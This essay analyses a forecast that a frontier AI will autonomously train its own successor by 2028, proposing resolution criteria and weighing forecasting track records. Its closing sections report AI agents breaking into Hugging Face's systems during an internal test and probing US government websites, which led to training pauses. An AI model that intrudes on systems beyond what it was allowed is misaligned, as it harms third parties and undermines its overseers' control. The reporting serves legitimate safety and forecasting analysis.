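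A model can also be better than its predecessor without any new research ideas, because more training compute alone can improve it. On the scale that Ho and colleagues used, ten times the training compute adds 0.168 × ln 10 ≈ 0.39 units, which is about eight months of ordinary progress. Research can also succeed without producing a better successor. According to a passage about Anthropic's methods that Willison (2026) quotes, a developer with a new compute multiplier can train the same model more cheaply instead of spending the same compute on a better one. Clark sets no minimum gain and no maximum cost, so a tiny improvement at enormous expense would meet his wording. Google DeepMind's threshold for automated research, by contrast, requires roughly comparable total costs.

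"Autonomously" is the hardest word to define. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who uses it must specify how much people are involved, and where. Technicians who replace broken chips do no research, so their work should not count as involvement in the research. Repeated approvals, however, can steer a project. Suppose 20% of a model's research plans would work, and a manager can recognise a good plan. If the manager keeps rejecting plans until a good one turns up, the chance of finding one within ten tries is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. The manager has then supplied the research taste without writing any code. A single budget approval does not steer the research this way, and neither does a safety reviewer who can only stop the run, but a reviewer who explains how to fix the problem is contributing to the research.

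How a company organises its work therefore affects the answer. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats closing the loop as a property of the development process, not simply of the model's autonomy. Two companies with identical models could get different results if one requires staff to sign off on every step. This difference matters if the forecast is about whether a model will train its successor, but not if it is about whether a model could.

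"Successor" could mean a fine-tuned copy or a new generation. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) explains that some researchers use "recursive self-improvement" even more loosely, for systems that improve their own prompts, tools or memory while the model stays frozen. Those systems produce no new model. A fine-tuned copy is a new model, but it inherits most of its knowledge from a pretraining run that people managed. The clearest case of a successor is a model that the AI has pretrained from scratch. A new version number doesn't show that a model is a successor, because a company can give one to any release.

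### Four test cases

Invented cases show how much these choices matter. In each one the agent is itself a frontier model.

| Case | "Could plausibly autonomously build its own successor" | "Able to autonomously train a successor version of itself" | An end-to-end example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reruns its developer's recipe with ten times the compute and gets a better model | No, because people designed the model | Yes, if running a recipe counts as training | Yes, on the same condition |
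| The agent improves a small open model, which remains far weaker than the agent | No | No | No |
| The agent does everything except approve the budget | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless "no people involved" rules out even one approval |
| The agent trains a better successor alone, and the company keeps it secret | Yes | Yes | Yes, but outsiders don't know |

The wordings differ most on whether the rerun counts. Someone who reads only Clark's closing sentence could call it a success, although it automates none of the decisions that his critics think will still require people.

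Agents on PostTrainBench improve small open models, which are not the agents' successors. A small model that trained a better version of itself would be the proof of concept Clark expects, but it would not satisfy his closing wording, because the trainer would not be a frontier model.

### Earlier attempts at precise wording

Manifold's *Any frontier AI company states AI fully managed >$1M training run* asks whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind will officially state, by the end of 2027, that an AI agent started and managed a training run costing more than $1 million. A person may authorise the project at the outset, but the agent must be able to change the settings without review and choose at least one important setting itself, such as the learning rate. The run doesn't count if the agent pauses it and a person has to approve resuming it.

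The cost threshold is less carefully defined. It is $1 million in the title but $10 million in the detailed rules, so a $5 million run would meet only the title's threshold. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes people who lose "otherwise-prescient" bets on technicalities of this kind. Even $10 million is low for a frontier company. If an H100 chip costs $2 an hour to rent and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, $10 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, or 7% of a 10^26-operation run.

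A more serious problem is that the market does not require the new model to be better than any other model. It could resolve yes if an agent reran a known recipe and chose its own learning rate, and it would resolve no if a real success were kept secret. The market price of 31% is close to Clark's 30% for 2027, but it does not independently support his figure, because it concerns a different event and apparently only two people had traded on it.

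*The Last AI Built by Humans*, published by 35 researchers in China in September 2026, proposes a broader scheme with five levels. At Level 1, AI carries out upgrades that people designed. At Level 2, it finds its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them. Levels 3 and 4 add decisions about what the model learns next and how it adapts after release. At Level 5, it can redesign the improvement process. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* reports that people still lead most of the development at the lower levels.

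The scheme separates running a recipe (Level 1) from changing how recipes are made (Level 5), which Clark's wording does not. But it measures control over the process, regardless of how large the system or the gain is. The researchers placed 5.9% of 491 existing papers (about 29) at Level 5, while sustained gains over several generations of models remained an open problem. A Level 5 system can therefore fall far short of Clark's event. The Rundown AI adds that even at Level 5 people may set objectives, control resources and veto releases, so the budget case would qualify as Level 5.

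*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) addresses part of this problem by grading the strength of the evidence separately from the degree of autonomy. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) shows how that can work in practice. Its researchers let a robot agent rewrite its own harness, the software around the model, and measured the results with an evaluator hidden from the agent. The improved harnesses passed 18 to 42 more of 99 unseen trials than the original. The agent could also rewrite its method for making improvements, but the robot touched the table in two trials with harnesses from the rewritten method and in none with harnesses from the original method. This broke a safety criterion the researchers had registered in advance, so they did not award the top level on their scale. If they had not registered the criterion, they could easily have dismissed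 the two touches as minor.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen measures instead of a single test. Several relate directly to Clark's event, including how far AI takes part in decisions such as launching training runs, which actions AI may take without approval, and how much computing power goes to a company's own agents. These measures show a trend better than they identify the moment when people become unnecessary. If people do only one essential job, such as setting the research direction, automating that job would bring about Clark's event but barely change the measurements.

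Some of the measures can also change for reasons other than AI taking over research. One such measure is the share of research spending that goes to compute. If compute takes two thirds of the budget and salaries take the rest, tripling spending on compute raises its share to 86%, even if AI has taken over none of the work.

### A model set of resolution criteria

The following rules apply to the question "Will a frontier model train a better successor, with no people doing the research or engineering, by the end of 2028?"

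1. The new model must finish training by 31 December 2028 (UTC). Evidence may arrive until 31 December 2029.
2. When the work starts, the trainer is its developer's most capable model, or several copies of it, and scores within 5 points of the highest known score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
3. From a recorded starting time, the trainer and any weaker AI systems it directs choose the data, network design and training methods, write the code, run the training and fix what fails. They may use everything the company knew at that time.
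4. People may set the goal of a better model, approve one budget, maintain the hardware, stop the work for safety reasons and decide on release. If they choose between plans, suggest changes or repair the software, the answer is no.
5. The AI systems pretrain the new model from scratch, and it beats the trainer by at least 4 points on the index, in repeated tests that neither model has seen. There is no limit on cost.
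6. The judges examine both models and complete logs of what people did. A company's announcement is not enough, but leaked records count if the judges can authenticate them.
7. Five judges decide by majority. An independent forecasting organisation names them before the end of 2027. None of them may work for an AI developer, own shares in one, or have a bet or published forecast on the question.
8. If the judges know the facts but the rules do not clearly cover them, the answer is no. If they cannot establish the facts, they publish a probability that the event happened, which replaces the yes or no.
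9. The judges separately publish a probability that some frontier model could have met these rules by the deadline but never had the chance.

Under these rules, the rerun and the small open model don't count as a model training its successor, but the budget case does. The secret success counts if good enough evidence comes out within a year.

The 4-point margin is a judgment. Anthropic's three latest internal models were 4.5 and 6 points apart on its own version of the index, so if the two versions use similar units, 4 points is slightly less than the smaller of those gaps. With a much smaller margin, measurement error could determine the result.

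The rule about judges addresses a weakness in existing questions. Another Manifold question, *Major progress will be made on building AI systems*, is about AI that can build better AI. Its author promised to follow the verdict of the *Forbes* writer who had made the prediction, even if everyone else disagreed. That settles the bet, but it lets the forecaster judge his own prediction. For the same reason, neither Clark nor Anthropic should decide whether Clark's forecast came true.

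Rule 8 will sometimes seem harsh. For example, if the trainer pays people to label data according to its instructions, the answer is no because the rules do not mention these workers, even though they make no research decisions. But Clark wrote "no-human-involved", and it is reasonable to count doubtful cases against such a strong claim.

### Who could know

The developer's staff could know that a model had trained its successor if they kept good records of who did what. But even they might not know whether a model could do it until they let it try, because success in small experiments does not guarantee success in a frontier run.

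Outsiders depend on what companies choose to reveal, and companies have reasons both to overstate and to understate how much of their research is automated. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that OpenAI has already written that it sees "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in today's systems, and ABC News covered Anthropic's announcement that Claude was helping to build its next version. Neither statement would meet the rules above. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could also understate automation for fear of government intervention. Individual researchers might play down AI's part in big decisions to protect their reputations. Official permissions can also mislead, because a person whose approval is required may approve everything without looking.

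Much of the most useful information is also the most sensitive. Chan and colleagues rate data on computing power and high-stakes decisions as highly sensitive, and note that many frontier companies stopped disclosing their pretraining compute in 2024. They recommend confidential reporting to governments, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Officials could use industry totals to follow the trend, but they would need access to a company's logs to determine whether one of its models had trained its successor. METR's visit to Anthropic shows that outsiders can get close to such evidence, even if the public then sees little of it.

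A company determined to hide that it had automated its research might succeed for some time. Anthropic noted in its June essay that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos (passage translated by 龙 in *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发，警告模型正逐步具备“自我升级”能力*). Anthropic was discussing an agreed pause, in which a developer that secretly continued could take the lead. A company that had automated its research might have a similar reason to stay silent, especially if an announcement would bring in regulators or show rivals what was possible.

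A company might not disclose that a model trained its successor, which lowers the chance of a yes on any question that requires a public admission, as Manifold's does. Suppose the ability has a 60% chance of existing by the end of 2028, a company that has it has an 80% chance of using it by then, and a company that uses it has a 75% chance of saying so in time. The chance of a yes would be 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 36%. Someone who fully agrees with Clark could therefore still bet against such a question.

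## How to judge the probability and the forecaster

Even if judges settle the question under strict rules, a single yes or no will be weak evidence about whether 60% was a sensible probability in May 2026. Readers can learn more by checking whether the number is consistent with Clark's other statements and how similar forecasts have turned out. They can do both before the end of 2028.

### Whether the numbers fit together

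Clark's 30% by the end of 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028 imply a 43% chance in 2028 if 2027 passes without the event (0.30 ÷ 0.70). If 2028 were no more promising than 2027, that chance would be 30% again, and the total by the end of 2028 would be

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 51%

The other 9 points must come from reasons to think success is more likely in 2028. Clark gives two. Models may become more creative as scaling continues, and he expects the first success to come from a model below the frontier, which could give frontier developers a method to copy. Both reasons support an increase, and one from 30% to 43% seems modest given how much models should improve that year.

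The rise is steeper than it looks, though, because a miss in 2027 would be evidence that current methods are not good enough. Suppose there is a 70% chance that they are good enough, and that otherwise the event cannot happen by 2028. For the overall chance in 2027 to be 30%, the chance that year must be 43% if the methods are good enough (0.30 ÷ 0.70). After a miss, the chance that they are good enough falls to 57% (0.40 ÷ 0.70). For the overall chance in 2028 to then be 43%, the chance that year must be 75% if they are good enough. Clark's numbers can therefore imply that the yearly chance with good enough methods rises from 43% to 75%. That is possible if progress is speeding up, but he gives no rate of improvement that would produce it, so his reasons support the direction of the change better than its size.

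A second check is that a harder event can't be more likely than an easier one it includes. The November forecasts from Lifland and colleagues pass this check. The forecasters give a 35–65% chance that AI that outdoes top experts at virtually everything will arrive before 2028, and they think a Superhuman AI Researcher, which is easier, will probably arrive by then.

Clark's figures fit less easily with his company's earlier forecast. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI", with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields, in late 2026 or early 2027. Clark confirmed in September 2025 that this was still roughly Anthropic's view, according to Greenblatt's Redwood Research post on the forecast. Greenblatt assumed the company meant a probability of about 50%, and he reads "powerful AI" as including full or nearly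 full automation of AI research.

On that reading, anyone who gave powerful AI 50% by early 2027 had to give automated research at least as much. Eight months later Clark gave automated research 30% by the end of 2027, which would be about 15% by the middle of the year if the chance were spread evenly. So he had become less confident, or he had never held the company's view that strongly, or he understands "powerful AI" differently. He does not discuss the difference in his essay. Becoming less confident would not be a fault, but readers should know that he probably did.

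### What one outcome can show

Forecasters are often graded with a score that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. If *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, then

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

| Forecast for the end of 2028 | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
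|---|---|---|
| 60% (Clark) | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 20% (an invented sceptic) | 0.64 | 0.04 |

Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes 60% and says so expects to score 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If they said 90% to sound bold, their expected score would be 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33, which is worse.

Clark gave two probabilities, so a fair grader would score both. His average score would be 0.325 if the event comes in 2027, 0.125 if it comes in 2028, and 0.225 if it comes later or never. He would do worse than someone who said 50% to both questions if automated research arrived in 2027, and slightly better than that person if it never arrived. Few people would rank the two forecasters that way, which is a good reason not to take a score on one event too seriously.

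The outcome should shift trust between the two forecasters by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened. If the event happens, the ratio is 0.60 ÷ 0.20, or 3 to 1 in Clark's favour. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.40, or 2 to 1 in the sceptic's favour. Neither result would be decisive, since a reader who began by trusting them equally would end up 75% confident in Clark's view if the event happens, or 67% confident in the sceptic's if it doesn't.

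It also could not show that either of them is well calibrated, which means that events they call 60% likely happen about 60% of the time. A grader would need about 100 separate forecasts to tell a well-calibrated forecaster from one whose "60%" events happen only half the time. Clark has given two on this subject, and they overlap.

### How nearby forecasts have turned out

Questions that settle sooner give more chances to compare a forecast with the result. The table lists those closest to Clark's and where they stood in early December 2026.

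| Forecast | When | What has happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | March 2025 | It has not arrived | Probably too early |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive: AI writes 90% of code by some point between June and September 2025 | 2025 | Anthropic reached this level in 2026 | Too early |
| *AI 2027*: a set of measurable predictions for 2025 | April 2025 | Progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace | Too early |
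| OpenAI: an automated research intern by September 2026 | October 2025 | OpenAI announced it on 6 September 2026 | None, by OpenAI's own verdict |
| Cotra: a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 | January 2026 | About a work week by September | Too late |
| Cotra: more than 100 hours by the same date | March 2026 | Probably close to the line | Unclear |
| Greenblatt: a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 | Before METR's report | About 1.7 times from AI, on METR's central estimate | Probably too late |

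Anthropic did not say exactly what would prove its forecast wrong, so Greenblatt supplied a test. The forecast clearly fails if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously cannot automate any of the following: AI research, the remote part of other scientific research, or most white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

He also shortened the timeline in *AI 2027* to 60% of its length to work out what should happen along the way if Anthropic was right. By September 2026, research engineers would work about 5 times as fast, and models would complete 90% of the engineering tasks that take a person at an AI company a few weeks. By December, models would fully or almost fully automate research engineering.

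So far, researchers have become much faster roughly on Greenblatt's schedule, but models are far behind it in working alone, which Clark's event requires. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold uplift, well past the first mark, though METR's figures suggest that the true uplift was lower. Models are much further from the second mark. Faisal, citing Naam's analysis, reports that OpenAI's models could handle tasks of only about 16 minutes at 80% reliability, and Google's only about 9 minutes. Some of those tasks may have been impossible, and Anthropic has published no comparable figure, but the gap between minutes and weeks is so large that these problems probably don't change the conclusion.

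Amodei's forecast about code shows why the choice of question matters, since a forecaster could have been exactly right about lines of code and still badly wrong about research. The forecast came true months late, at least at Anthropic. The Decoder reported in 2026 that Claude was writing over 90% of the code there. But Greenblatt notes that in autumn 2025 AI probably already wrote most of Anthropic's finished code, and staff reported working only 20–40% faster.

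The AI Futures Project graded its own AI 2027 scenario in February 2026. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted. For example, the best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, while the scenario had predicted 85%. OpenAI's annual revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion rather than $18 billion. With data up to July 2026, the overall pace rose to about 75% of what the scenario had predicted.

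These percentages depend on choices the graders made. In February, averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, while the graders' preferred method, averaging over categories, gave about 65%. Progress in time horizons was either on schedule or a third too slow, depending on which version of the forecast was used, because the graph published with the scenario contained an error and did not match the underlying model. The project deserves credit for making predictions specific enough to be proved wrong and for publishing the spreadsheet.

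A reader can use the pace to correct the scenario's dates. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described a takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence that lasted through 2027, or from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from 28 to 44 months after publication, or August 2027 to December 2028. The takeoff would therefore end before Clark's deadline at 75% of the pace but after it at 65%. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected an even later takeoff because they thought growth in computing power and staff would slow.

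By November their forecasts looked too slow instead. METR's report implied that AI's speedup of progress was five months ahead of the scenario and much greater than their August model had allowed. This is consistent with the 75%, which averages over many measures, but it shows that the overall pace in 2025 poorly predicted how much AI speeds up progress, the measure that matters most here.

OpenAI met its deadline for an automated research intern, but this is weak evidence of forecasting skill because OpenAI set the date, wrote the definition, did the work and announced the result. Meeting the deadline is better evidence that the company can plan a year ahead than that it will have an automated researcher by March 2028.

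Cotra's January forecast is the clearest miss in the other direction. She gave a 60% chance that the time horizon would be between about 15 and 40 hours at the end of 2026. She abandoned the forecast seven weeks later, and by September the horizon had reached roughly the top of her range, with months to go. Missing a 60% range is not unusual, but she titled her correction "I underestimated AI capabilities (again)", and repeated errors in the same direction are a better sign of bias than one large error.

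It may never be clear whether Cotra's replacement forecast, a horizon of more than 100 hours, was right. If the horizon was 40 hours in early September and doubles every 3.6 months, it will be about 83 hours at the end of December. Measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on METR's original tasks, and most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates. If the measurements are consistently off by a factor of 2.3, an error ErnestScribbler considers, the true figure could be anywhere from 36 to 190 hours. Cotra anticipated this difficulty and made her guess conditional on METR being able to measure the horizon.

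Greenblatt has both overestimated and underestimated the pace of progress. In 2025 he saw fairly good arguments that progress could be very fast that year, with an 8-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he concluded that progress had been only somewhat faster than in the past. That autumn he argued from the long-run trend, which implied a 16-hour horizon by the end of 2026. METR listed a model with at least that horizon in May 2026, almost eight months earlier.

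His expected speed-up for 2026, which Mowshowitz reports, also looks too low. If he meant the part due to AI, METR's central estimate is well above his range, but the low end of METR's range falls within his, so he may still turn out to have been right.

Most forecasts due in 2025 were too early and most for 2026 were too late, so no simple correction, such as adding a year to every date, would fix both. The pattern suggests that forecasters rely heavily on what happened in the previous six months. Forecasts that moved sharply in November 2026 deserve some of the same suspicion, because a single report caused much of the movement.

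### What insiders know and what they stand to gain

People at AI companies see models months before anyone else, along with the results of training runs and failed experiments. Clark works at one, but he writes that he reasoned primarily from public information, so his forecast doesn't deserve extra weight for inside knowledge. What he knew privately may still have affected which public evidence he found convincing.

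METR's visit to Anthropic is an unusual test of whether inside knowledge matters. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, but after studying internal data, most of them concluded that progress had doubled. They took no payment and did not depend on the company's success, so their change of mind is better evidence than statements from employees. Mowshowitz argues that outsiders should have expected the team to change its mind, because people with access to such data had been calling it alarming for months.

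In April, before the visit, the AI Futures Project noted that some researchers at AI companies whom it respects expected automated research sooner than it did, and said so in private as well as in public. It wrote that this "does count for something" but gave it little weight because many other researchers expected later dates. The private claims are useful evidence because they are unlikely to be made to raise money. There is still a selection effect, because people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join a company like Anthropic.

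Money and reputation also influence what companies publish, and can push them to either overstate or understate their progress. Anthropic recently sold shares to the public in what Newsroom America calls a "blockbuster" offering, and investors may pay more for a company that seems close to automating its own research. But Anthropic also has reasons to play down its progress, because crossing its own threshold brings extra safeguards and more attention from governments. Anthropic said in its August report that AI had not yet doubled the pace of research, but METR thought the company's July models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. If they had, a reader who automatically lowered Anthropic's public figure to correct for self-interest would have ended up further from the truth.

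A better method is to ask how much more likely a statement would be if it were true. Suppose a reader gives automated research a 40% chance by the end of 2028. Suppose also that company leaders would predict it 90% of the time if it were coming, and 60% of the time if it were not, because optimism is good for business. A prediction from them should then raise the reader's estimate only to

(0.4 × 0.9) ÷ (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 50%

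If leaders would make the prediction equally often whether or not the event is coming, it should not change the reader's probability. A measurement that is three times as likely if the event is coming as if it is not would raise a 40% probability to 67%. Readers should therefore give insiders' measurements more weight than their predictions, and give the most weight to measurements that someone else has checked.

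Outsiders have interests too. A forecaster known for early dates, or a critic known for doubting them, has a reputation to lose by changing sides. Willingness to risk it is a good sign. Lifland and Kokotajlo published what *AI 2027* got wrong, and Patel gave up a forecast he had defended in public. Clark has not yet had to do either with his 60% forecast, so he can't yet be judged on this point.

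### What combining forecasts adds

Averaging two forecasts has a guaranteed benefit. Take the 60% and 20% forecasters again, whose average is 40%. If the event happens, the average scores 0.36, while the two individuals score 0.40 on average. If it does not, the average scores 0.16 and the individuals 0.20 on average. The gain is 0.04 both times, and in general

score of the average forecast = average of the scores − variance of the forecasts

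The more the forecasters disagree, the more averaging their forecasts helps. The average may not score better than the best individual forecaster, but nobody knows in advance who that will be.

Averaging cannot remove errors that everyone shares. If each forecaster's estimate has an error of variance *v*, and any two errors have a correlation of *r*, the error of an average of *n* forecasters has variance

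*v* × [*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *n*]

Averaging ten forecasts cuts the variance by 90% if their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten cuts it by only 45%, and even a thousand would cut it by just under half. Forecasts about AI are highly correlated because most forecasters read the same few sources. Several of the early dates published in November rely on METR's report, so they are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts.

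According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, respondents to a survey of forecasts for 2025 expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. Respondents also expected the leading AI companies to earn about half as much combined revenue as they did. Pooling many opinions did not prevent these errors, which went in opposite directions.

Panel medians are still a useful starting point, especially because the panels include people who do not follow every new model. But the panels in METR's and the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys answered before the November report, so a sensible reader would start with a probability between their medians and the estimates of forecasters who study AI research closely, then adjust it for new evidence.

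### Signs to watch in 2027 and 2028

Evidence is harder to explain away when it is chosen in advance. Most of the thresholds below extend figures from 2026, and some depend on companies continuing to publish those figures.

| By | What to check | Raises the probability | Lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2027 | Greenblatt's test of Anthropic's forecast | Staff at an AI company say models can do nearly all AI research | AI passes no part of the test (a small change) |
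| Summer 2027 | How fast Anthropic's models gain AECI points | 37 or more a year | Below 20 a year |
| August 2027 | Anthropic's research and development work by level of automation | Claude leads over 75%, and does some of it with no people | Claude leads under 50%, and does none alone |
| Autumn 2027 | The task length OpenAI's models manage at 80% reliability on staff's own work | More than 2½ hours | Less than an hour |
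| November 2027 | AI-designed evaluations | METR uses some in its own research | METR still finds none useful |
| March 2028 | OpenAI's automated researcher | It chooses its own research questions for months | It works only on assigned questions |
| May 2028 | A small model that trains a better successor from end to end | Outsiders confirm an example | Nobody has shown one |
| July 2028 | Full-scale training at a frontier company | A model is already running the whole job | People still choose the plans |

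For AECI, 37 points a year is roughly what Greenblatt's formula implies if the true uplift was about eightfold, not the twelvefold that Anthropic's staff reported in October 2026. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before the acceleration. The 75% comes from extending a straight line through Anthropic's figures for February and August 2026. For OpenAI, 16 minutes would become about 2 hours and 40 minutes in a year at METR's current rate of one doubling every 3.6 months. Naam found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than that between June and October, so reaching 2 hours and 40 minutes would be a significant acceleration.

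The evaluation test is small, but it deserves attention because it measures judgment. METR rated the best designs "clearly below the bar" a year ago, and newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now reach "borderline above the bar". Hong's similar tests use Epoch AI's own work. A model that met Epoch's standard for an employee before the end of 2027 would weaken the sceptics' main argument.

The absence of an expected sign can change a forecast more than its appearance would. Clark expected a small model to train its successor within a year or two of May 2026. Suppose such an example would appear by May 2028 in 90% of the cases where a frontier model trains its successor by the end of that year, and in 50% of the cases where none does. Seeing one would then raise a 60% forecast to 73%, but not seeing one would lower it to 23%. The drop is larger because a frontier success with no small one before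 it would be surprising, while many things could still go wrong after a small success.

Readers should not apply such a correction separately to each row, because the signs overlap. Faster progress at Anthropic would probably raise both its AECI scores and the share of work that Claude leads, so seeing both rise is only slightly better evidence than seeing one rise.

The July 2028 sign is the least ambiguous. A frontier pretraining run takes weeks or months, and the research, small experiments and later training take more time. Unless that process becomes much shorter, a model must start by about the middle of the year to finish its successor by the end of December. If none has started by then, an actual example in 2028 would be unlikely, though Clark's closing sentence could still come true because it requires only the ability. A law or an agreed pause would also lower the probability immediately,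 however good the models were.

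## What a miss by the end of 2028 would show

If the event has not happened by the end of 2028, Clark thinks "we will have revealed some fundamental deficiency within the current technological paradigm" and that human invention will be needed to move things forward. He makes no exception for a law or a pause, though either could prevent the event even if the models were nearly ready for it.

On a weak reading, Clark's claim is only that the methods of the day lacked something, which is hard to deny if nobody has automated AI research by the end of 2028. That would be true even of methods that needed just one more year, and few people would call that lack fundamental. Clark's mention of human invention suggests a stronger claim, that more chips, data and training would not make up the shortfall.

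The best argument for the strong claim is based on the number of organisations trying. Besides the large companies, Clark lists Recursive Superintelligence and another start-up, Mirendil, which wants to build systems that excel at AI research. One company can fail because of bad management or a wrong bet. But if all of them fail, despite different staff, different strategies and hundreds of billions of dollars, the most likely cause is something they have in common, and they all use the same paradigm.

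The argument is weakened because the companies also face the same deadline, limited supply of chips, possible government intervention and growing worry about safety.

### How likely a deficiency would be after a miss

Suppose a deficiency makes the event impossible by the deadline, so that a miss is certain if there is one. Clark's 60% leaves a 40% chance of a miss overall. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

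P(deficiency | miss) = P(deficiency) × 1 ÷ 0.40

| Chance of a deficiency beforehand | Chance after a miss | Chance of the event by the deadline if there is no deficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 67% |
| 20% | 50% | 75% |
| 36% | 90% | 94% |

After a miss, a reader who initially gave a deficiency a 10% chance should still think that something else was probably to blame. A reader who started at 20% would be undecided. A miss "reveals" a deficiency only to a reader who started at about 36% or higher, because only then does it leave little room for other explanations.

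Starting that high is awkward for Clark because he would have to be 94% sure that sound methods would produce the event in time. That would leave only 4 of the 40 percentage points for delays, chip shortages, laws and pauses combined.

His claim also affects forecasts for 2029. Someone who is 90% sure in January 2029 that the paradigm is deficient should give success that year less than a 10% chance, unless people invent something new. Clark's figures imply a 43% chance of success in 2028 after a miss in 2027. Someone who gives 2029 the same chance can be at most 57% sure that the paradigm is deficient.

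The calculation also favors Clark because it ignores the chance that people might repair a deficiency before the deadline. If they had one chance in four of doing so, a 36% starting probability would rise to 68% instead of 90%. A miss is weaker evidence for anyone who expected one. If someone gave the event a 20% chance, the divisor is 0.80, so the same 36% rises only to 45%. Greenblatt, who expected full automation around 2030 or 2031, would have little reason to change his mind about the paradigm.

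### A failed forecast tests several assumptions

The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point to knowledge in general in 1951. A hypothesis yields a prediction only when combined with other assumptions. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but we cannot tell which by logic alone.

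Astronomers faced this problem twice in the nineteenth century. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, they kept the theory, gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets, and found Neptune. They later searched for another planet, which they called Vulcan, to explain why Mercury also strayed, but no such planet existed and the error was in Newton's theory.

Clark's forecast rests on a similar bundle:

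sound paradigm + enough time + enough chips + nobody holds back → the event by the end of 2028

For the public to count it as a success, people outside the company must also learn of it, and the definition must cover it.

Bayes' rule helps to estimate how likely each explanation for a miss is, which logic alone cannot do. Suppose a reader accepts Clark's 60% and splits the other 40 points in advance, with 18 for a deficiency, 12 for a delay, 7 for restraint and 3 for a lack of chips. After a miss, the chance of a deficiency is 18 ÷ 40, or 45%. If records then show that the leading companies worked at full speed with plenty of chips, it rises to 18 ÷ 30, or 60%. If 10 of the 12 points for a delay were for 2029, and that year also passes without the event, it reaches 18 ÷ 20, or 90%. With this additional evidence, Clark's conclusion could become reasonable a year after his deadline.

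### Delay, chips, secrecy and definitions

| Explanation for the miss | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|
| A short delay | In 2029 a model trains its successor with methods that existed in 2028 |
| Scarce compute | Models choose and run small experiments as well as people do but wait for chips, and the developers with the most chips get furthest |
| A secret success | Logs, leaks or an audit reveal a successor that a model trained by the deadline |
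| An unclear definition | Judges agree about what happened but not about whether it counts |
| Deliberate restraint | Companies decided to stop while results were good, and results return to trend when work resumes |

A short delay is the most ordinary of these explanations, and forecasters should expect it often. Clark puts 30 percentage points of his 60% forecast on 2028 alone. If he spread them evenly over the year, a six-month delay would move 15 of them past the deadline and lower his forecast to 45%.

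A shortage of chips is more likely to delay a capable model than to prevent one, but research also has to compete with customers for chips. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because heavy use of GPT-6 Astra had strained its capacity, Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Safety work uses chips too. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models adds about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work, according to 刘 (2026) in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*.

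A secret success would look like a miss from outside. If 5 of Clark's 60 percentage points are successes that nobody discloses, outsiders would see no success 45% of the time, and a reader who began with a 20% chance of a deficiency should raise it to 44%, not 50%. A success could stay secret without any conspiracy. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better ways to detect misuse. A model could be in use inside a company for months before the public could test it.

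### Deliberate restraint

Developers have already held back for safety reasons. In July 2026, during an internal security test, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites that attack and early signs that Astra might be critically dangerous at hacking as the reasons for slowing down in August. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*.

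OpenAI paused training again in late September after its agents behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites. It said it expected to have to "hit pause" in future too (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). Four weeks later it announced that it had resumed training, with internet access barred (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

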